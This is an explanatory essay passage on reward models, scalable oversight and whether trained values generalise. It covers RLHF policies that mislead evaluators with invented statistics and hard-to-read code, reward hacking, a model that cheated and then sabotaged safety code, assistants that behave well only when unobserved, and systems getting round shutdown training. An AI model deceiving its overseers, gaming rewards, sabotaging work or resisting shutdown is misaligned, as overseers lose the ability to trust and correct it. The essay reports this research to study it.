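Using the log probability as the reward may help explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose a persuasive wrong solution raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% when the judge doesn't have the answer, but lowers it from 99% to one in a million when the judge has it. If the judge has the answer for 1% of prompts, such solutions add 0.094 to the average reward through the other prompts and subtract 0.138 through the known ones, so they lower it overall. If the reward were the probability itself, they would add 0.089 and subtract only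 0.010. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the penalty would be smaller if the judge were less certain when it has the answer.

The problems with known answers also came from the same easy set as the rest. The experiment doesn't show whether known answers to easy problems would keep a judge accurate on much harder ones, or on tasks such as creative writing that have no single correct answer.

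### Rule-checked rewards

A program can check some answers without a learned reward model. In maths, it compares the final answer with an answer key, and in coding, it runs the submitted code against tests. DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, with rewards of this kind. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning because of reward hacking and cost.

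A rule's main advantage is that its accuracy doesn't depend on whether an answer resembles earlier ones. If a more capable policy solves a problem by a method that no earlier policy used, a learned reward model may misjudge the solution, but the rule still scores it correctly because the final answer matches the key. Developers also don't have to retrain the rule as the policy improves.

However, a rule-based reward covers only what the rule checks. Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy with the correct answer included in each prompt, then replaced it with a random one for testing. A policy rewarded for matching an answer key learned to justify whatever answer it was given. A policy rewarded by a learned judge, which assessed whether the reasoning led logically from the question to the answer even if the answer was wrong, avoided this and solved over 80% of the test problems. METR also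 found that capable systems sometimes exploit weaknesses in the programs that score them.

Rules also give no guidance when every attempt at a problem fails. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the untrained policy got all eight attempts wrong on 823 of the 5,584 training problems, so an answer key would have given all eight the same reward. The team tried giving wrong answers partial credit, based on the judge's estimate of how far the reasoning got before its first error. On hard problems, the policy reached 75.7% on the maths test with this partial credit and 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference well within the noise.

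Adding a learned judge to a rule-based reward can also improve accuracy on one test while reducing it on another. Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy on reading-comprehension questions, rewarding exact matches with the correct answer. They then added a judge's score for whether the passage supported the answer. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test of whether the policy followed the passage even when it contradicted common knowledge. But average accuracy on the original kinds of question fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and on one dataset it fell below that of the untrained model.

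### Rubrics and where learned judges remain

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers still need people or learned judges to score the answers. Developers can make a learned judge's task more specific by giving the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely cause, recommending a safe dose and saying when to see a doctor. The judge checks each one, and the reward combines the results.

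A rubric makes a vague question about quality easier to answer and shows developers which criteria the policy is improving on. But the policy earns no reward for anything the rubric omits. It can also still exploit a judge that checks the criteria poorly, as the policies trained on GPT-4o-mini's checks of medical answers did.

Developers nevertheless use learned judges of this kind to train some of their most advanced models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that DeepSeek-V4 (2026) replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that follows a rubric, with the policy itself acting as the judge. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (2026) uses a judge that writes its own rubric and ranks answers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Neither developer states in its report whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

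DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers, so the judge improves with the policy but is likely to share the policy's mistakes. Rentschler and Roberts' policy also judged itself and eventually learned to approve its own wrong answers, though a rubric may make that harder.

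## What happens when people can no longer judge the answers?

Fresh labels, known answers and searches for overrated outputs all require someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. On hard enough tasks, people can't, because they lack the time, skill or information.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

New labels can correct the errors that distribution shift causes. But if the labels themselves are wrong in a consistent direction, collecting more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose 60% of labellers would choose a persuasive wrong answer over a plain right one. With five labels, the chance that most favour the right answer is 32%. With 101 labels, it falls to 2%.

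Careless mistakes, by contrast, tend to cancel out as more labels are collected. If everyone recognises the right answer but a quarter of the labels flip at random, the majority of five labels is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost always right.

Testing on held-out pairs doesn't expose an error that labellers make consistently, because the same kind of people labelled those pairs. A reward model can match its labellers perfectly on everything the policy writes and still give its highest scores to persuasive mistakes. The proxy reward then equals the gold reward, and the error is in the gold reward.

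Reward models learn some labelling errors and not others. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attribute this to neural networks' tendency to fit simple patterns first. A pretrained language model already has some concept of a correct sum, and if that concept explains most of the labels, it is easier to fit than scattered mistakes. But "agrees with the user" is also a simple rule, and it explains many labels if labellers like being agreed with.

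### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more persuasive. They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. In one task, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In the other, it writes a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The team could check people's judgements because groups of readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests.

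Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, with three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

For the questions, the team used two learned reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's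 verdicts (0.63).

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Verdicts that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, they ended up doing worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

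The evaluators tried just as hard, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. The trained model's arguments contained invented statistics and selective quotations from the passage, and they were consistent where the original model's were contradictory. Its programs were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to locate.

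When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of mistakes in the labels from those of the reward model's own mistakes. The specialised reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, so some of the persuasive tricks may have exploited the reward model more than they exploited those people.

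The models were also small, and training hardly improved their ability to do the tasks, so persuading the evaluators was one of the few ways left to raise the score. The evaluators mainly lacked time, which developers can fix by paying for more. It would be harder to judge the answers of a policy that is better than any available expert.

### Training on easy problems and scoring hard ones

One approach is to collect labels only on problems where people judge reliably, and hope that the reward model applies the same standard to harder ones. This could work if judging an answer is easier than producing one. A wrong step in a long proof may be the same kind of mistake as a wrong step in a short one.

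Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), using competition maths problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained both the policy and the reward model on levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as problems nobody could label. Their main reward model judged each step of a solution as well as the final answer.

Sun and colleagues first used the reward model to choose among sampled solutions by weighted voting, in which each solution counts towards its final answer with a weight that depends on its score. This beat a plain majority vote, and by a wider margin on the hard problems. With 34-billion-parameter models and 1,024 solutions per problem, accuracy across all difficulty levels reached 52.5%. The best plain majority vote from a policy of that size trained only on easy problems reached 46.0%, with 256 solutions. Weighted voting also beat best-of-n, which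 they suspect overoptimised the reward model.

The gains carried over to code. A reward model trained on introductory programming problems picked the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% with a single sample to 10.7%, and the number of competition-level problems solved from none to 3 out of 100.

Reinforcement learning gives much weaker support. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter policies on 500 test problems. When the training problems include levels 4 and 5, only the reward model scores answers at those levels.

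| Training method | Training problems | Accuracy, levels 1–3 | Accuracy, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Easy | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO, answer key only | Easy | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO with reward model | All | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Repeated DPO with reward model | Easy | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Repeated DPO with reward model | All | 49.6% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. Just over half of the test problems were hard, so the rise from 15.3% to 16.0% on hard problems means about two more were solved. With repeated DPO, adding hard problems that only the reward model could score cut the number of hard problems solved from about 42 to 28. The team also chose when to stop each run by checking accuracy on validation problems from all five levels, which requires answers to hard problems that a developer in this position wouldn't have.

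The reward model was therefore useful for choosing among solutions to harder problems, but training a policy on its scores for those problems helped little or did harm. This fits the overoptimisation experiments, in which too much optimisation also did harm. Maths is also a favourable case, because a valid step is valid at every level of difficulty. A reward model that can recognise a good short story may have learned much less about what makes a novel good.

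### Weak teachers and strong students

The other hope is that a model trained on flawed labels for hard tasks will do better than the supervisor who provided them. A strong language model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only need to draw out that ability. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

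They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

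The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to a factor of ten million. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels, raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the strongest student.

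Results were much worse for reward modelling. On the comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was only slightly weaker. Fine-tuning the student first to generate the text in the comparisons, without the labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment, which could be found only by checking against correct labels, brought the total to 30–40%. Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling is so much harder than the language tasks.

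Students with much weaker teachers first improved and then got worse, often within a single pass through the data, which is why there was a best moment to stop training. They seem to have learned the task first and the teacher's mistakes afterwards. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes, which is encouraging, but this may not hold for human teachers, because a language model trained on human writing has had far more practice at predicting people's mistakes than a small neural network's.

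The experiment probably also made the tasks too easy to learn from weak labels, because the students had read human discussions of similar questions in pretraining. A model with abilities beyond any person's could not have learned them that way. Burns and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such reward models on new datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion. The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one at a time and testing on the others of the same kind. Ordinary students often matched or beat their teachers on the dataset they were trained on, but gained much less, or fell behind, on the others.

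Their remedy penalises the student's hidden representation for drifting from that of the original language model. Yang and colleagues used a similar method to preserve pretrained knowledge. In one case, the penalty raised the student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored 2.61 points below its teacher.

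Le and colleagues also report a student that recovered 1,537.5% of the gap. A percentage that large is possible only if the teacher and the ceiling are almost equally accurate. On that dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on correct labels was hardly better than the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so we can learn little from this result about weak teachers and strong students.

### Reporting the truth or predicting approval

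Both hopes require the reward model to learn what the labels are meant to measure, not just what the labellers would say. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why the data may not determine which of these the model learns. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the picture still shows the diamond, even though the system may have predicted the tampering.

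The developers train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond safe?", on cases people can check. One possible reporter translates the system's internal information into an answer. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer whenever the person is right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty. Suppose the engineer has labelled 1,000 programs without a mistake. One reward model scores programs by whether they work, and another by whether the engineer would approve them. Both fit the labels equally well. Then a better policy starts writing programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. The first model gives these programs low scores and the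 second gives them high ones, but the developers could not have told from the existing labels which model they had.

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 programs already had hidden faults and the engineer approved them. If each reward model assigns 95% probability to its verdict, the average loss is 0.051 for the approval predictor and 0.110 for the truth reporter, so training now favours the wrong model. Labelling more programs of the same kind doesn't change these averages and strengthens the evidence against the truth reporter.

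Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of both cases. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal under the training reward in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, as long as the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that do equally well.

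The assumptions are strong. Real networks train on limited data and don't reach the optimum, which is why Burns and colleagues' student models could do better than their teachers. Training also favours whichever solution is simplest for the network, which could help or hurt. Predicting approval requires modelling how people reason and what they overlook, while reporting the truth requires translating the system's concepts into human ones, and nobody knows which will be simpler for a very capable system. A reward model's loss function, however, measures how well it predicts labellers' choices, so a model that tracks the truth instead departs from its objective.

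Several attempts to get truthful answers don't rely on more labels. One approach in ARC's *ELK prize results* compares two situations that look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A reporter that predicts human beliefs gives the same answer in both, so developers can reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by letting irrelevant hidden details affect its answers.

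Another approach is to read the correct answers from the network's internal activations. Burns and colleagues found some support for this on a subset of their language tasks. A linear classifier trained on the activations reached 72% accuracy on the original large model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The student had represented the correct answers more clearly than its outputs showed. But training the classifier required correct labels, which are unavailable when people can no longer judge the answers.

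Wen and colleagues tried a detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. It did little better than guessing on their own models, which had become misleading through ordinary training. Detectors that work on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces by accident.

Harris and colleagues instead describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe a better one when the model is in use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check people's answers to one-digit additions. The reward for approving a wrong answer was often at least as high as the reward for rejecting it, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the prompt described the evaluator as impossible to sway, which no training prompt had done, the model wrongly approved answers 21.6% of the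 time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions.

This is only a demonstration. Three of the nine runs failed to learn the distinction, and the model could presumably already do one-digit addition. The descriptions were also accurate because the team had chosen the evaluator's weakness themselves. Developers who don't know how their labellers go wrong can't describe those errors in the prompt.

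### Helping people judge

Developers can also try to improve the labels by helping people judge the answers. Burns and colleagues note that such methods usually rely on some structure in the task, for example that it splits into parts or that an answer is easier to check than to write.

Recursive reward modelling splits up the work of judging. Suppose the policy writes long research reports that no labeller can assess alone. Developers first train helper models on smaller tasks that people can judge directly, such as checking a calculation or deciding whether a cited source supports a claim. People then use the helpers to compare whole reports, and those comparisons train the reward model for the main policy. That policy can then help people judge harder tasks.

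Errors can build up from one stage to the next. If each of five stages gets 95% of judgements right and every mistake carries over, only 77% are right at the end. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler chain without human judges, in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one. This helped on chess puzzles, where models had learned poorly from much weaker ones. It helped a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

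A critique model points out faults in an answer. This helps if people find a fault hard to spot but easy to confirm, as with a bug in one line of a long program. How much it helps depends on which faults it finds. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. Suppose a critic could find the bug in 80% of those accepted programs, and people always recognised a real bug when it was pointed out. They would then accept 9.6% of wrong programs, but if the critic found only 30% of the bugs, they would still accept 33.5%. A critic can do very well on average because most bugs are easy to find, yet miss many of the bugs in programs that people accept. It can also lead people to reject correct answers by making false but convincing complaints.

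In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment could invent statistics without anyone objecting, but an opponent would have had a reason to check them against the passage. Debate works to the extent that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. A judge with three minutes may still pick the wrong side if the false claim takes a minute to follow and the refutation takes an hour.

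Researchers measuring how far assistance extends people's ability to judge answers need a task that experts can judge reliably and the assisted people can't on their own. Sun and colleagues describe this design, called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model's help and experts check the results. If non-experts are right 60% of the time alone and 80% with help, and experts are right 90% of the time, the help has closed two-thirds of the gap between non-experts and experts.

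The result depends heavily on which errors the test includes. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of assisted judging, apart from one study of critiques, had not tested their methods on subtle, misleading errors. Their own evaluators had some assistance because they could run each program on any test they liked, but the policy's wrong programs often passed those tests. A fair trial would therefore use answers from a policy trained against the assisted judges, because training against unassisted judges doesn't teach a policy to exploit the weaknesses that remain with assistance. Sandwiching also requires problems that experts can check. On harder problems there is no reliable verdict to compare with the assisted one, so developers have to assume that the method still works as it did on the problems experts could check.

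## Will values learned in training carry over to more capable systems?

A reward model scores a policy's outputs during training. Developers then usually release the policy without it, and the policy acts on whatever habits and aims it learned in training. More capable systems will meet situations and produce plans that no reward model has scored. Researchers disagree about whether a system's values will generalise to these cases as well as its abilities do.

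Pessimists and optimists usually describe their dispute in terms of generalisation. A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its alignment is how well its aims match what its developers intended. Pessimists think capabilities generalise further than alignment, so a system that becomes much more capable will keep its skills but not its good behaviour. Optimists think alignment generalises further than capabilities.

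Both slogans combine two separate questions: whether the reward model scores new behaviour correctly, and whether the policy adopts the aims the scores reflect. The optimists' arguments are mostly about the reward model and the pessimists' mostly about the policy, so both could be right.

### Judging and doing

People generally find it easier to say what they want than to make it happen. Someone who can't engineer a virus can still object to releasing one, and young children know what they want years before they can get it. Optimists infer that a reward model trained on human preferences can judge plans far beyond what current systems could carry out. They compare this to computer science, where checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it.

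They also point out that training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarise text cost only thousands. They take this as evidence that a language model has already learned a great deal about human values from what people write, so preference data only has to train it to use that knowledge. On this view, a more capable model learns more about people, so alignment can improve along with capabilities.

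A reward model can also be more cautious than a system learning a new skill, which has to try actions with uncertain results. When the reward model's estimate for an output is uncertain, it can give a low score, and the policy usually loses little by avoiding that output. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic scores apply this kind of caution, but they also steer the policy away from some good answers.

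For learned reward models, these arguments are weaker than they first appear. A scalar reward model may add only a small output layer to a language model, but that layer relies on the whole model. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training the layer alone usually gave the worst results. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, student models gained far less from weak labels in reward modelling than in language tasks, so preferences were harder to learn in that setting.

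Even if judging is easier on average, a policy can search for cases the reward model gets wrong. Optimists accept that this can happen, particularly when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model and no penalty limits how directly it optimises the score.

### Why capabilities might carry over further

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the pessimistic case in 2022. He expects that at some point an AI system will start to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and predicts that the system's alignment will prove shallow at the same moment. The system doesn't have to redesign itself first, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

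His explanation is that a system learns to reason accurately and plan well from many different training tasks, because the same logic applies everywhere. But a good planner can pursue almost any goal, and learning these skills does not move the system's goal towards the one its developers want. Better planning also works against some restrictions that developers add. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody shuts it down, so a better planner has more reason to get round a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

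Soares imagines a company that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to let operators remove them from a game, to leave the landscape intact in Minecraft and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes much more capable. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its training to accept shutdown stops working.

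Other pessimists argue that experience corrects a model's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken values. For example, a quirk in the training data might teach a model that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. If it uses a wrong logarithm to design a bridge, the simulated bridge collapses, and the model has a reason to find the error. Flawed labels might also teach the model to want to make users dependent on it, as well as to be kind. Acting on that desire causes no similar failure, and if the model notices the desire, it can only judge it by the values it already has.

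Mistakes in training may also do less harm to a model's capabilities than to its values. If developers accidentally train a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it will forecast the weather poorly but still know more than before. A small mistake in the preference data, however, can favour the wrong aim. If a flattering answer scores 0.93 and an honest one 0.90 because labellers like flattery, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of 0.01 raises the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one about 20-fold.

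Optimists reply that preference data corrects a system's aims just as experiments correct its beliefs, and that developers can produce more of it with AI help. This is a good reply as long as training continues and the labels are right. After release, a false belief keeps causing failures that the system can notice, but a wrong aim may cause none from the system's point of view, so people have to notice it.

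### The comparison with human evolution

Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it made them want food and sex rather than want to spread their genes. Once people understood reproduction, they invented condoms. Their abilities, meanwhile, carried over to problems their ancestors never faced, such as landing on the Moon.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training. Animals learn over billions of steps during their lives, but what a generation has learned is lost when it dies, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next one. AI training directly changes the network that does the learning and keeps the result. Its closest human counterpart is therefore lifetime learning, while selection is more like developers choosing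 their training code.

Even under the revised analogy, developers may choose rewards that suit today's conditions but go wrong in later ones they didn't foresee. Similarly, someone designing early humans might sensibly have given them a taste for sugar, considering the foods then available, without foreseeing soft drinks.

It is also unclear how far people have departed from what natural selection favoured. Most still want food, status and children, and humans have spread across the planet, but in many countries people have too few children to replace the population. Selection had no intentions, so whether this counts as failure depends on which aim one attributes to it. Human evolution is a single example with a disputed outcome, so it is weak evidence for either side.

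### Correct scores and adopted aims

Even a perfect reward model doesn't determine the policy's aims, because it scores only the policy's behaviour. One assistant might refuse to help with fraud because it wants to protect people, and another because it expects its developers to be checking. Both refuse throughout training and deserve the highest score. They behave differently only when the second assistant is confident that nobody is checking.

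The optimists' arguments are limited because a system can know exactly what people would approve of without aiming for it. Some optimists also say that they don't fully understand how reinforcement learning gives a policy its values.

Some researchers argue that a policy trained on a reward won't necessarily try to maximise it, because the reward only determines how training changes the network. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it might become honest, learn to lie only when they can't catch it, or learn something stranger. People's brains also learn from reward, yet most people don't seek out cocaine. If these researchers are right, a flawed reward model could still produce a policy with good aims, and researchers should study which aims a given series of rewards tends to produce.

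Pessimists reply that the developers themselves rely on feedback. Developers can replace a signal that has broken down only after they notice the problem, and whatever they use to notice it, such as user complaints or safety tests, is another imperfect signal. If developers keep adjusting the system until the complaints stop and the tests pass, they select for systems that look fine by those measures. Pessimists conclude that more feedback isn't enough without some understanding of what is happening inside the system.

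Optimists argue that people's judgements are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, and that people can reliably say they don't want to be killed. But people can apply that judgement to a particular plan only if they understand what the plan would do.

The outcome also depends on how developers use the reward model after training. If they use best-of-n, the reward model scores n answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A correct reward model can then reject bad answers whatever the policy's aims, provided that at least one of the n answers is good. A policy released without the reward model has no such filter, so its behaviour depends on what it learned.

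### Training that fails despite correct scores

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that fail to generalise even though the reward is correct. They start from the idea that a model may behave like a mixture of policies, and that reinforcement learning may change the proportions of the mixture without changing the policies.

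Their main experiment uses two policies called Alice and Bob. Each multiple-choice question is labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. The team wrote 1,500 example responses to 375 questions and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, until it responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. The reward was based on an answer key and did not depend on the names.

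The model learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose under label A and fell to zero under label B. Three other language models showed the same pattern, including one with 27 billion parameters.

| Language model | Label A, before | Label A, after | Label B, before | Label B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% | 63.0% | 40.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% | 79.1% | 38.5% | 0% |
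| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% | 91.8% | 44.3% | 0% |

When the team trained Gemma 3 1B on label B instead, accuracy rose under B and fell to zero under A. Loss of ability can't explain the drop under A, because the questions are identical under both labels. A developer who looked only at the training questions would have seen steady improvement.

The effect doesn't depend on the artificial labels. In another version, one policy answered science questions and the other answered questions about a reading passage, with no label on either. Training on the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17.2% to 34.3% and lowered accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero.

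This doesn't depend on the names either. The team built a model that answered correctly under label A when it reasoned in English and under label B when it reasoned in Chinese. Training on B, with a reward that didn't depend on the language, raised the share of Chinese reasoning under A from 40% to 95%, and the share of correct answers under A fell from 55% to 11%.

### How training chooses between policies

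Barzdukas and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Each policy i in the mixture has a share w(i), set by an adjustable number η(i). The shares are proportional to e^η(i) and sum to one. If r(i) is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and R is the average for the whole mixture, training changes η(i) at the rate

w(i) × (r(i) − R).

Policies that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If several tie for the highest, the one that starts with the largest share increases its lead.

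Suppose three policies start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. In training, the two larger ones earn full reward and the smallest earns none. By the time the smallest has fallen to 0.6%, the formula gives the largest 81% and the second 18%. If the largest behaves badly outside training and the second behaves well, training has made the bad behaviour more common even though the rewards were correct. The largest policy's advantage grows because of this particular update rule. Under the natural gradient, another rule the paper discusses, policies with equal reward keep their relative shares, but training still doesn't favour the better-behaved one.

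Training on a wider range of tasks helps only with the tasks it includes. In a version with six labels and twenty policies, each policy answered questions under three of the labels and refused the rest. After training on labels A, D and F, the model followed the one policy that answers under all three. Its accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the other three.

Another version tested repeated retraining. Each question had a year from 2024 to 2027, and each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first the model usually followed the 2024 cutoff. After training on questions from 2025, it followed the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, and after training on questions from 2026, it followed the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Under the low-stakes argument, this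 kind of failure would be tolerable only if each year's mistakes did little harm.

The team built all of these mixtures deliberately, and no policy in the last version answered a question from 2027. The results show that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces it. A refusal by a small language model also isn't the same as an aim. For the failure to arise naturally, a system would already need to contain policies that differ sharply outside training, and to recognise which tasks resemble training. The second condition is plausible, since Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that frontier models can tell artificial tests from real use.

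### Misbehaviour that spreads

Alice's good behaviour continued to depend on a label, but narrow training can also change behaviour much more broadly. Barzdukas and colleagues cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task made it misbehave in many unrelated situations.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have a similar effect. A language model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. The scoring on the coding tasks wrongly gave full marks for cheating, but that mistake doesn't by itself explain the sabotage, so the language model had apparently learned something broader than a way to pass tests.

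The researchers largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated and was still rewarded for it, but the changed instructions altered how this affected its behaviour elsewhere. This is good evidence that scores alone don't determine what a policy learns. Harris and colleagues' descriptions of the evaluator rely on a similar idea.

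These results give some reason for optimism, because if bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task, good behaviour might too. But nobody can yet reliably predict whether a trained behaviour will spread widely or stay confined to situations like those in training.

### Supervision and autonomy

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people will use AI systems. Optimists tend to picture people working alongside the system and approving its important steps. If it finds a new way to design a drug or avoid a tax, people can approve or reject the method before the system uses it, and developers can add those decisions to the preference data.

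Pessimists tend to picture a system that works alone for long periods. A group of mathematicians could spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, because they would think of ideas, discard the ones that didn't hold up and build on the rest. An AI system that did this in every field would keep creating options for itself that didn't exist during its training, so its own discoveries would cause the distribution shift.

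A more capable system could keep improving at mathematics without people, because a program can check its proofs however advanced they become. No comparable program can check whether people would want what a new discovery makes possible, so the system's values would depend on what it had learned from people earlier.

Constant supervision would remove much of this problem, though people would still have to understand what they were approving. Both sides could therefore agree on how training works and still disagree about how much autonomy developers will allow. Supervision is slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to reduce it. Optimists suggest that a system could ask people whenever it was unsure, but this works only if the system recognises when it is unsure and has adopted the aim of asking.

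### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Several parts of the dispute can be tested. The results of the tests below would not settle how a far more capable system would behave, but each would support one side on a particular point.

| Disagreement | Possible test | Result that would favour optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Is judging easier than doing? | Train a reward model on a weak policy's answers, then test it on much stronger policies' answers to problems with known solutions | The reward model stays accurate on problems that the weak policy couldn't solve |
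| Does a correct reward give a policy the intended aim? | Train ordinary language models with correct scores, then observe them on tasks they can't recognise as tests | They behave as well as they did in training |
| Do wrong aims persist? | Give a model a known false belief and a known bad aim, then train it on unrelated problems until it is much more capable | The bad aim fades as readily as the false belief |
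| Do trained values survive large gains in ability? | Compare a system's behaviour before and after a large gain, with no new preference data | Its good behaviour survives in areas where its abilities are new |
| Can people keep up with autonomous systems? | Let systems work alone for increasing periods, then have experts review what they did | Longer periods bring no more serious violations of what people wanted |

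The results could also be mixed. A reward model might still score stronger policies' answers accurately, while the policies trained with it behave differently outside training. This would support the optimists' view that reward models can stay accurate as policies improve, but also the pessimists' concern that the policies' aims may not carry over.

Soares says that good answers to moral questions would not change his mind, because a system can learn to give them without being motivated by them. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, but he can't specify those thresholds beforehand. He thinks most of the early evidence for his view has already appeared, and acknowledges that people who are unconvinced now may stay unconvinced until it is too late.
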